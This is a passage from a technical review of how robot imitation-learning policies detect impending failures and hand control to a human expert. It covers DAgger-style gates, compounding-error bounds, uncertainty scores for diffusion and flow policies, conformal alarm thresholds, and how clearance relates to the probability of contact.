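| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 3 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 2 |

On this robot, the thresholds for taking and returning control were equal, and both methods used the same rule for calling the person, so the improvement must have come from using measured disagreement to decide when to return control. With SafeDAgger's rule, the network often predicted too early that the policy could resume control, and five trials ran out of actions.

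The trials in the last column matter more for collisions. In them, the policy never handed control to the supervisor, although its true disagreement with the supervisor was high. This accounted for every failure under LazyDAgger's rule. Measured disagreement can't solve this, because it is available only after the supervisor has taken over. Hoque and colleagues' later method, ThriftyDAgger, replaced predicted disagreement with the novelty of the state and an estimated risk of failure.

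### When the distance misleads

Disagreement can be low in a dangerous state even if the measurement is exact, because a badly fitted policy sometimes matches the expert by chance. This happened in the dangerous regions of Menda and colleagues' pendulum experiment. A gate could return control to the policy at such a moment, just before the policy's action went wrong. Requiring agreement over several steps in a row would make this less likely.

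Disagreement can also be high when the difference is harmless. If the expert would carry the ring across an open table at 60 mm per second and the policy carries it at 50, the disagreement is 100, four times the threshold in the example above. Two people demonstrating the task could easily differ by that much. Raising the threshold to 100 would prevent the false alarm, but the gate would also accept a sideways error of 10 mm per second during the descent, which uses up 2 mm of clearance in a fifth of a second.

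Squaring the difference also removes its direction, so an error that takes the ring towards the second peg gives the same number as an equal error away from it. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) describe the same problem on a motorway. A policy that merges left and one that merges right can be equally far from the expert's action, even when only one of those lanes has a car in it.

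The direction of a deviation can strongly affect whether a policy fails. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well driving policies make ordinary turns in simulations built from real recordings. In one experiment, the researchers selected turns that a policy normally completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Rotating the car towards the inside of the turn made one policy fail in 3 of 17 turns and another in 5 of 27. Rotating it towards the outside made a third policy fail in 14 of 44. None of the three policies failed when the car was rotated by the same amount in the opposite direction. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

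These errors are in the car's heading, not its action. But when the experimenters made the car follow a wrong plan for half a second inside the junction, it ended up turned by 3 to 6 degrees and shifted by no more than 10 cm. The failures were mostly on the same side as before.

### From one wrong action to a whole run

A gate evaluates a single step, while collision risk covers a period of time. Several theoretical results connect the two by bounding the harm a given error rate can cause over a run of $T$ steps.

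Suppose that in the states the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, and that each step can cost at most 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that cloning can then add a cost that grows with the square of the run's length. If $J$ is the total cost of a run,

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

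The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each. After it, the policy may be in states for which it has no data and could get every remaining step wrong, adding at most $T$ to the cost. Multiplying $T$, $\varepsilon$ and $T$ gives the bound. With 100 steps and one mistake per thousand decisions on the expert's data, one would expect 0.1 mistakes per run, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost really is this large on some tasks.

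DAgger trains the policy in the states that it reaches itself, and this makes a better bound possible. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in those states, and let $u$ be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert acts at every step afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

For DAgger itself there is also a constant term, and the number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$.

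The bound depends on $u$. If the expert can bring the ring back on course within about three steps, $u$ is around 3 and the bound on the extra cost in the example is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. If the wrong action jams the ring against the peg for the rest of the run and even the expert can't free it, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the bound is 10 again. The linear bound is an improvement only if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes, as Ross and colleagues point out, and many collisions leave the expert no way to recover.

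Both bounds also treat an action as either right or wrong. That works for the buttons of a video game, but a robot's velocity is continuous. A policy that outputs 10.01 mm per second when the expert would choose 10 counts as wrong. By that standard it is wrong at almost every step, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and neither bound is useful.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore uses the size of the error instead. Its main result is much more pessimistic than Ross and Bagnell's. It proves that, in some tasks, the error during a run exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for any learner that produces a smooth policy with one fixed action per observation, even if the expert is equally simple and the system is stable, meaning that a disturbance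 dies away without steering.

A small initial error soon becomes large if it grows exponentially. For example, an error of 0.1 mm that grows by 20% at each step passes 2 mm after 17 steps and reaches about 24 mm after 30.

The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, and copying that expert would make the other system unstable, so small errors would grow there. Both systems are stable when left alone, but doing nothing would be a poor imitation of either expert. In a simulation of such a task, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a network trained on squared error drifted badly within 30 steps. Taking random actions or no action produced larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy.

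This proves that such tasks exist, but not how common they are among real robots. The result also has exceptions. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) drifted less in the simulation, and so did diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. The result assumes that nobody corrects the learner, so it isn't an argument against DAgger. However, if the system itself may be unstable, no method that only watches the expert can avoid exponential growth of the error in every case. Without further assumptions, a small disagreement on recorded demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the robot will be close to its intended path when it reaches the peg.

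### Prediction error and actual driving

The theory describes the worst case. To find out what usually happens, one can train many policies, measure how much each one disagrees with the expert on recorded data, and then let it drive. Engineers call the test on recorded data *open-loop* and the driving test *closed-loop*, because when the policy drives, its actions affect what it observes next.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested 45 driving networks in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. They compared each network's average squared steering error with the share of trips it completed in a town and weather not seen in training. The correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They had left out the worse half of the networks, which narrows the range of errors and tends to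 weaken a correlation, but nobody would consider using those networks.

Disagreement with the expert predicts how well a policy drives much better when the recorded data include states that a good driver would avoid. The correlation of 0.39 came from a forward-facing camera on a car that the expert drove normally. When the experimenters disturbed the expert's driving, so that the recordings included recoveries, the correlation rose to 0.54. With two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, which gave views like those from a car that has turned off course, it reached 0.77.

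In tests by Codevilla and colleagues, two networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The first usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and such a short mistake has little effect on an average over hours of driving. Codevilla and colleagues also suggest that a steady error is worse than a fluctuating one. For example, if a ring policy's sideways error alternates each second between 1 and −1 mm per second, the ring is where it should be after four seconds. A steady error of 1 mm per second has the same average squared error but leaves the ring 4 mm off. However, adding up the errors over several steps did not improve the correlation with driving performance in their tests. The networks only steered, while the expert supplied the throttle and brake, so the prediction error did not include braking.

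Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a newer policy that also controlled its speed, on much longer and busier routes. The two measures that Codevilla and colleagues had found most promising had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with an overall driving score, and the best existing measure reached 0.61. Aich and colleagues then gave each error more weight where the policy was uncertain, which raised the correlation to 0.69 when they estimated uncertainty with dropout and to 0.80 when they used an ensemble.

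This is some of the best evidence for combining the two warning signs, but it has limitations. The measure's weights were tuned, and many of the 82 variants were the same network at different stages of training or with different amounts of dropout. On the longer routes of a test with a small real car, the plain action error had a higher correlation with the driving score than the weighted one. The measure also ranks whole policies, which is easier than identifying the moment before a collision.

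Results from 2026 still show little connection between distance from the expert's path and driving performance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for seven policies and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and closed-loop driving score. Policies closer to the expert tended to score higher, as expected, but with only seven policies the result could easily be chance. A NAVSIM score that checks each recorded plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress had a much stronger correlation with closed-loop score, 0.90 across eight policies. The collision part alone reached only 0.45.

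That last number is weak evidence against collision checks, because all eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on the collision part, which left little difference to correlate. The driving score also penalises slow driving, and cautious policies drive more slowly. *iPad* (2025) reports that, across 20 saved versions of one system, better collision scores on recorded data went with worse closed-loop driving. Its explanation is that the cars in a recording can't react to a changed plan, so the check counts some collisions that real drivers would avoid. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this lack of reaction among the structural reasons why tests on recorded data disagree with closed-loop tests, along with the difference between the states the expert visits and those the policy visits.

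*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one policy's plans were from the path that a human had driven through the same scene. The median distance was 1.2 m in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in runs that the policy completed. An alarm that went off at large distances would therefore have tended to flag the completed runs rather than the collisions. This doesn't mean that staying close to the human's path causes collisions, because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the scene and the time the policy had to wander from that path.

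In a second, better-controlled comparison from the same study, Zhang and colleagues smoothed the middle of each plan while keeping its end point fixed, which changed the average distance from the human path by about 3 cm. The overall driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100 for one policy and from 27.8 to 37.3 for another, even though smoothing had moved the second policy's plans slightly further from the human path. The average distance didn't reflect jerks and sharp turns that the car's controller couldn't follow.

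Gao and colleagues found a similar gap even for a maneuver as basic as a turn. Four policies made acceptable plans for 86% to 95% of recorded turns, but when they drove by themselves, they completed 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the policy and the simulator. In one simulator, 48% of the failures of six released policies came from leaving the road, nearly always by touching something fixed beside it. Only about a tenth of failures were collisions with other vehicles in which the policy was at fault.

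Many of these failures came from tiny errors. Gao and colleagues took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This prevented 36 of the failures. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions prevented three. Because the angles were the same, the squared distance between the original and rotated plans would be the same in both tests.

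### Judging a takeover after it has happened

So far the disagreement has served as an alarm. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether an alarm came at the right time. In this method, which is for vision-language-action models, the alarm goes off when the model's internal features differ too much from those from successful demonstrations. The expert then takes control and finishes the task.

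During the expert's first few actions, the software makes two comparisons. It checks whether the expert reverses the robot's last movement. If the robot was moving forwards and the expert immediately pulls it back, the alarm probably came too late. The software also computes what the policy would have done in each of the states that the expert passes through. If the two sets of actions agree throughout and there was no reversal, the alarm probably came too early. The alarm's threshold $\gamma$ then changes by the rule

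$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma\,e^{-\beta y}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a late alarm, −1 for an early one and 0 if neither comparison is conclusive. With $\beta=0.1$, a threshold of 10 drops to about 9.0 after a late alarm and rises to about 11.1 after an early one. Unlike squared distance, the check for a reversal takes direction into account.

Zhao and colleagues tested TimelyDAgger on 15 combinations of task and model, using three models and 11 simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and opening a drawer. It was best at detecting failures in 13 combinations. It also produced the best policy after retraining in 13, compared with full demonstrations, a simulated human gate and a gate called Diff-DAgger, all using the same number of expert actions. In one cube-stacking task, its policy succeeded 81% of the time, against 49% for the next best.

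In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues fixed the moment of takeover in advance. After retraining, the policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80, again with equal amounts of data. When the expert takes over early, much of the data covers things the policy can already do. Adjusting the threshold also gave better results than leaving it fixed on both tasks where they compared the two.

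The human gate in these simulations was a rule designed to intervene only after a failure, and a real person might well do better. TimelyDAgger still came first on a real robot with the board in either of two new positions. The robot had to pick up a cable, pass it between its grippers and plug it into the board. The real-robot results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method.

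The threshold is tuned to collect useful training data, so it may be poor at predicting collisions. It doesn't change after a run with no alarm, so a missed collision doesn't make the next alarm earlier. If the expert takes over and the policy's actions match the expert's to within the tolerance, the software treats the alarm as premature and makes the next one later. This can happen when the ring is just above the peg, even if the tolerance is wide enough for the ring to hit the peg.

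## Uncertainty scores and alarm thresholds for newer robot policies

When EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger were published, most policies output a single action for each observation. Many newer policies are *generative*, meaning they randomly sample an action from those that are likely given the demonstrations, so the same observation can lead to different actions. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and removes noise in small steps until an action remains. A *flow-matching policy* also starts from random numbers but moves them towards an action along a learned path, which is usually faster. Vision-language-action models now typically use flow matching. These policies tend to plan a chunk of several actions, execute the first few, and then plan again.

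### Why an ensemble's variance misleads

If the demonstrators passed an obstacle on both sides, a generative policy chooses one side instead of averaging the two routes. But if five such policies choose independently, some will go left and others right, so the variance between their actions will be high even though all five plans are good.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) demonstrated this in *Diff-DAgger* with a simulated point that could travel around a circle in either direction. An ensemble could distinguish the demonstrated paths from unfamiliar areas, but its members disagreed at the fork between the two directions, even though the demonstrations covered it well. Planning in chunks makes the disagreement worse because two good plans that start close together can be far apart by their last step.

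Ensembles also take a lot of computation. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses π0.5, a vision-language-action model with 3.6 billion parameters. Few laboratories would want to train five models of that size and run them all at every step. The newer scores therefore need only one copy of the policy, sometimes with a small extra network.

### Unfamiliar observations

The most direct replacement ignores the actions and measures how unusual the observation is. *Random network distillation* does this with two small networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful runs. It has no way to learn them for observations of a kind it has never met, so the distance between the two outputs measures unfamiliarity:

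$$s_{\text{RND}}(o)=\lVert f_\theta(o)-g(o)\rVert$$

If $g$ outputs (3, −1) for a familiar view of the peg and $f_\theta$ outputs (2.9, −1.1), the score is 0.14. If $g$ also outputs (3, −1) for another view but $f_\theta$ outputs (1, 0.5), the score is 2.5.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, a method whose best score estimates how densely the training data cover an observation. They train a flow model to turn random noise into observations from successful runs, then run it backwards to turn observations into noise. Unusual observations produce noise further from the centre of a bell-shaped distribution than familiar ones do. The score, logpZO, is the squared distance from that centre and took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute.

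Seligmann and colleagues measure how far the policy's internal features, taken just before its last layer, are from their average over the training data. Deviations count for more in directions where the training data vary little. The method needs no additional network, only one pass through the training data beforehand.

All three are substitutes for an ensemble's variance that take less compute. Like the variance, they rely on the assumption that failures happen in unfamiliar states. That assumption can be wrong, since a new tablecloth can raise the score without affecting the task.

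### Spread among sampled actions

Since a generative policy can produce many actions for the same observation, another option is to sample a batch and see how much they vary. Their variance would fail at the fork just as an ensemble's does. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use *entropy* instead, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups, however far apart the groups are. Their method is called FIPER. For each step $i$ of the plan, it divides the range of possible actions into bins and computes the share $p_{ik}$ of the samples that fall into bin $k$. For one component of the action, the score is

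$$s_{\text{ACE}}=\sum_{i}\Big(-\sum_k p_{ik}\log p_{ik}\Big)$$

Suppose the ring policy can pass an obstacle on either side, and half its samples move left at 10 mm per second while half move right at the same speed. The variance is 100, but the samples occupy only two bins, so the entropy for that step is log 2, or 0.69. In another state, the samples are spread evenly over eight bins between the same two extremes. The variance falls to about 33, even though the samples no longer show a clear plan, while the entropy rises to log 8, or 2.08. Entropy correctly ranks the second state as more uncertain, while variance ranks it as less uncertain. But entropy is zero when every sample makes the same wrong movement, so it can't detect that error.

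### Inconsistency between successive plans

When a policy plans ten actions and executes two, the remaining eight cover the same moments as the start of the next plan. If the two plans disagree about those moments, the policy may be switching between incompatible options. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a score called STAC that measures this. It draws a batch of plans each time and compares the two batches as distributions, so that a policy which always has both a left-hand and a right-hand option doesn't look inconsistent. The differences then add up over the run:

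$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

The policy executes $k$ actions before each new plan and has replanned $j$ times by time $t$. The term $\bar\pi$ is the part of the old plan that overlaps with the new one, $\tilde\pi$ is the matching part of the new plan, and $\hat D$ measures the difference between two batches.

On a real robot that had to push a chair to a target position, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. In simulations where the policy failed while sticking to a consistent plan, it detected only 44% of failures. Agia combines STAC with a general-purpose model that checks the video for lack of progress, and together they detected 93% of those failures. The general-purpose model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is too slow to warn of an imminent contact. These tests counted a run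 as a failure if the robot didn't finish the task, regardless of whether it hit anything.

Using a running total can also delay a collision alarm. Suppose successful runs add about 1 per second to the total and the threshold is 12. If a run goes normally for five seconds and then starts to add 3 per second, the alarm comes more than two seconds after that change. Römer and colleagues found that running totals detect failed runs mostly because those runs last longer. FIPER adds up only the most recent scores, which gave much earlier alarms.

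Drawing batches of samples is also slow. Xu and colleagues needed 1.45 seconds per step for STAC with 256 samples, even when they ran the samples in parallel. Seligmann and colleagues avoid extra samples by comparing the plan the robot was already following with the next one. They divide the difference by how far the arm moves during the overlap, because the same mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. Before smoothing, a 1 mm difference gives a score of 0.05 if the arm moves 20 mm and 0.5 if it moves only 2 mm, as in a slow descent. Hung and colleagues' variance, by contrast, shrank as the arm slowed down near an object.

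### The policy's own denoising error

A diffusion policy learns by removing noise: training adds known random noise to an expert's action and penalises the network for predicting that noise badly. Diff-DAgger turns this penalty into a score. The policy produces an action $a$ for the observation $o$. The software adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ to that action and measures how well the same network can identify it:

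$$\mathcal L(o,a)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-f_\theta\big(o,\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\,t\big)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The symbol $t$ is the stage of the denoising process, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the action remains at that stage. In practice, the software averages over a batch of random draws. The error should be small where the observation-action pair resembles the training data. It can be small for both the left-hand and right-hand routes, because the network has learned to denoise both.

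Lee and colleagues set the threshold at a high quantile of the errors on the training data and call the expert only when the error exceeds it for several steps in a row. They tested the rule in simulation on stacking cubes, pushing a T-shaped block, and plugging in a charger. They trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, then ran it 100 times per task without help. In predicting failures, the rule had an F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct, 42.7% higher on average than the variance of five policies. Failure meant not reaching the goal within the time limit, so the result doesn't measure the collision rate, even for the charger, which needs a precise fit.

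### How successful runs set the threshold

None of these scores has a natural danger level. *Conformal prediction* sets one from successful runs alone, which suits robotics because successes are easy to collect and crashes are not. The basic version works like this:

1. Let the finished policy perform the task until there are $N$ successful runs that played no part in training the policy or the score.
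2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Choose the acceptable rate of false alarms, $\alpha$, and sort the $N$ peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In use, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 19 successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. With the runs' peak scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold's position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. The peak of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

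This argument needs no assumption about how the score behaves, but the limit it can guarantee depends on the number of successful runs. With ten successful runs, as in Agia's chair task and FIPER's two real-robot tasks, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed is 1 in 11, or about 9%, even with the threshold at the highest peak. A limit of 0.1% would require 999 successful runs.

FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies during the run. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin wide enough that most of those runs stay below the threshold from start to finish. A score that is normal while the gripper closes can therefore trigger an alarm during the approach. The limit on false alarms still applies to the whole run.

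The limit holds only for successful runs that resemble the calibration runs. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel a robot had to fold, or changed the colour of the towel it used to clean up a spill, thresholds from ordinary runs sometimes marked nearly every run as a failure, including the successes. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness for vision-language-action models facing clutter, new lighting or reworded instructions. The limit is also an average over many possible calibrations, so one unlucky set of 19 runs can give a threshold that is too low for that robot.

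More importantly, conformal prediction sets no limit on missed collisions. The calculation uses only runs that did not end in a collision, so it cannot show how high the score rises before one. An alarm that goes off at random in 5% of runs satisfies the guarantee but misses 95% of collisions. Agia et al. and Römer et al. both acknowledge that guaranteeing detection would require data from failures. Detectors trained to predict failure also need such data. *ContactGuard* (2026), for example, learns from labelled clips of the moments before contact.

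The choice of calibration runs can even make a collision alarm worse. A run in which the ring scraped the peg and then slid on still counts as a success, so its peak score goes into the sorted list. If the scrape raised the score, the threshold rises with it. Calibration for a collision alarm should therefore exclude any run with unwanted contact, which requires a way to detect contact during those runs.

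### Detection rates and warning times

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, including putting a square onto a peg, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They used 2,000 runs in simulation and 50 on the robot. Balanced accuracy, using the best score in each setting, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages are somewhat optimistic, since nobody knows in advance which score will do best. LogpZO was the most consistent of the nine. On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful run would have finished.

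Xu and colleagues measured task completion and did not count collisions. In one of their examples from the peg task, the score passed the threshold when the square slipped out of the gripper, so it detected the error promptly but only after it had happened.

FIPER requires two signs at once: observations that are unfamiliar according to random network distillation, and high entropy in the sampled actions. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They often changed the objects or their positions to provoke failures. FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 78%, against 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. The average hides a trade-off that depends on how the two signs are combined and how the threshold is set:

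| Signs required | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms among successful runs | Average time of alarm, as share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | One constant value | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both | Conformal band over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | One constant value | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The setting that detected 91% of failures also gave a false alarm in about a third of successful runs. Römer and colleagues prefer it because it gave the best combination of accuracy and speed. It is the only threshold in the table without a conformal guarantee, since a run that stays below the limit most of the time can still exceed it at some point. The two thresholds with a guarantee gave more false alarms than the 1% to 10% they were set for, probably because many test runs involved changed objects.

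The alarm times are hard to interpret for collisions. They are measured from the start of the run, so an alarm 30% of the way through could come well before a failure or well after it. FIPER's tests, like FAIL-Detect's, recorded only whether the robot finished its task.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the robot's current run more directly with successful ones, using stored camera views and action chunks. Every 0.2 seconds, the software finds the stored moments that look most like the present one, then measures how closely the views match and how far the planned actions are from the recorded ones. It calls the operator if either measure falls outside its limit twice in a row.

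The limits come from six demonstrations that the policy never trained on. Each limit is set so that about 5% of the moments in those demonstrations fall outside it. This is simpler than conformal prediction, but it doesn't bound the share of runs that cross a limit, because 5% of moments can be spread over far more than 5% of runs.

Tang and Zhi tested the alarms on a robot opening the lid of a box. In ten runs they moved the box by 5 cm, which made the grasp fail, and in ten others they left it in its usual place. AutoIntervene called the operator in all ten failed runs and in none of the normal ones. LazyDAgger's rule caught 40% of the failures and called unnecessarily in eight of the ten normal runs. A gate based on random network distillation caught 80% and called unnecessarily in nine. Tang and Zhi set the older methods' thresholds by those methods' rules, so part of the difference may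 come from the thresholds and not the scores. When they removed the comparison of camera views from AutoIntervene, it caught none of the failures, as the policy was still planning movements suited to the box's usual place.

An alarm counted as correct if it came within three seconds after the failed grasp, so this test doesn't show whether alarms can warn before contact. Their value for training is clearer. After two rounds of corrections prompted by alarms, average success over seven real tasks rose from 31% to 80%, compared with 69% when a person decided when to take over. Using alarms also took about a third less of the operator's time.

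FoMo-FD, a failure detector for surgical robots by Huang and colleagues, also reached a high detection rate, and over many more failures than AutoIntervene's ten. It uses a *world model*, a network trained on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show a few steps later from recent images and the commanded movements. The score measures how unusual the actual image is. Huang and colleagues tested the detector on two tasks in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two on a real robot (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt). With a camera at the robot's wrist, it detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and gave two false alarms in 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera further away, it detected only 46% of failures.

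They also ran several of the other scores on the same recordings. These are the results with wrist images, or with the policy's actions for the last two rows:

| Score | All failures | Ring misaligned with post (20 runs) | Shunt misaligned on insertion (10 runs) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 13 | 8 | 2.5% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 13 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 3 | 10 | 2.5% |
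| Entropy of sampled actions | 29.4% | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Disagreement of three policies | 32.2% | 1 | 0 | 2.5% |

Of these tests, the two in the misalignment columns come closest to the case of a ring 3 mm off its peg. The scores based on the policy's actions detected very few of these misalignments. The ensemble found one in 30, and the entropy score found five in 30. Huang and colleagues adapted these scores for their own policies, which were neither diffusion nor flow-matching models, so entropy might do better on the kind of policy it was designed for. Even so, the gap between scores that use camera images and scores that use actions is large.

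None of the 20 types of failure was a collision as such, and the alarms came after the trouble had started. FoMo-FD's average delay from the onset of a failure was 0.98 seconds, and 2.33 seconds for the misaligned ring. An arm moving at 20 mm per second covers about 20 mm in the shorter of these times, ten times the clearance of the ring in Oh and Matsubara's task. (The tally of detections deliberately left out alarms before the onset, so it can't show how often the detector gave advance warning.)

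Seligmann and colleagues' detector for vision-language-action models raises an alarm if the policy's internal features are unusual or its successive plans disagree. They tested it on two models and six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if some threshold would detect every failure with no false alarm, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 depending on the task and model. The detector added only 1% to 2% to the computing time. Their test counted task failures, not collisions. They warn that the detector can miss a policy that fails with normal features and consistent plans, for example by confidently stopping.

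### Rare collisions and small tests

Failures were common in most of these tests. Four fifths of Huang and colleagues' runs failed, and Lee and colleagues chose policies that failed about half the time. A robot in regular use should collide far less often, so any given alarm would be less likely to signal a real collision risk.

Suppose a robot collides in one run out of 1,000, and its alarm detects 90% of the collisions and goes off in 5% of the other runs. In 100,000 runs, there are 100 collisions, and the alarm detects 90 of them. It also goes off in 5% of the remaining 99,900 runs, or 4,995 times. The share of alarms that precede a collision is therefore

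$$\frac{90}{90+4995}\approx 0.018$$

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct, or about one in 56. The same calculation with Huang and colleagues' rates gives just under 4%. In their test, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms were correct, only because failures were more frequent.

Raising the detection rate hardly helps, since even if the alarm in the example caught all 100 collisions, under 2% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of runs would raise that share to nearly half, but conformal prediction can guarantee this rate only with the 999 successful calibration runs mentioned above, and raising the threshold would make the alarm miss more collisions. Whether false alarms matter depends on what the alarm does. A brief pause in one run out of 20 may be acceptable, but an operator who is called and finds nothing wrong 55 times out of 56 may stop taking the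 calls seriously.

Rare collisions also make the detection rate hard to measure. Suppose a test includes $n$ collisions and the alarm catches all of them. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 30 collisions and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and with 300 it could be about 1%. The approximation is slightly too high for small numbers, and the exact limit for ten is 26%. AutoIntervene's perfect record in ten runs with the displaced box is therefore compatible with missing a quarter of such failures, and its miss rate on other kinds of failure could be higher. Heo and colleagues' test of an ensemble on a real arm had seven collisions, so even if the ensemble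 had caught them all, its miss rate could have been as high as 35%.

At one collision per 1,000 runs, collecting 30 collisions would take about 30,000 runs, so researchers provoke failures instead. Huang and colleagues provoked 230 of their 320 failed runs, for example by opening the gripper or shifting the commanded movement. The detector caught 98.7% of the provoked failures but only 87.8% of the 90 that the policy produced by itself. Provoked failures are probably more abrupt and therefore easier to detect, so a test that relies mostly on them can overstate how well an alarm will work in ordinary use.

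## Why both indicators can be low beside an obstacle

Policy uncertainty and expert disagreement are both computed from actions, and neither formula includes clearance. The robot collides when the position error its actions produce is larger than its clearance from an obstacle. A policy that lowers a ring can therefore have the same variance and disagreement with 2 mm of clearance as with 20 mm, although it is far more likely to collide with 2 mm.

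### The probability of contact in one dimension

Suppose that the ring moves down a straight channel with a clearance of $c$ on each side. Its sideways error $e$ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The ring touches a side if the error exceeds $c$ in either direction, so

$$P(\text{contact})=P(|e|>c)=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{s}\right)\right)$$

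where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable lies less than $x$ standard deviations above its mean. The ratio $c/s$ is the clearance measured in standard deviations, and the factor of 2 covers the two sides.

With $s$ = 2 mm and $c$ = 2 mm, the ratio $c/s$ is 1. $\Phi(1)$ is 0.841, so the probability of contact is 2 × (1 − 0.841), or about 32%. With $c$ = 20 mm, the ratio is 10 and the probability is about 10⁻²³. The variance is 4 mm² in both cases.

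The formula also gives the largest variance that keeps the risk at a chosen level. For a risk of 1%, $c/s$ must be at least 2.58, which means that $s^2$ can be at most about $0.15\,c^2$. The permitted variance grows with the square of the clearance:

| Clearance on each side | Probability of contact at a variance of 4 mm² | Largest variance for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 32% | 0.6 mm² |
| 5 mm | 1.2% | 3.8 mm² |
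| 20 mm | practically zero | 60 mm² |

No single limit on the variance suits both the narrowest and the widest of these channels. A gate with a limit of 0.6 mm² would trigger a request for help in the wide channel at a hundredth of the variance that is acceptable there. A limit of 60 mm² would leave the policy in control in the narrow channel even when the probability of contact was about 80%. A limit of 6 mm² would still allow a 41% probability of contact in the narrow channel. A limit of 0.15 on the ratio $s^2/c^2$ would work everywhere, but computing that ratio requires knowing the clearance.

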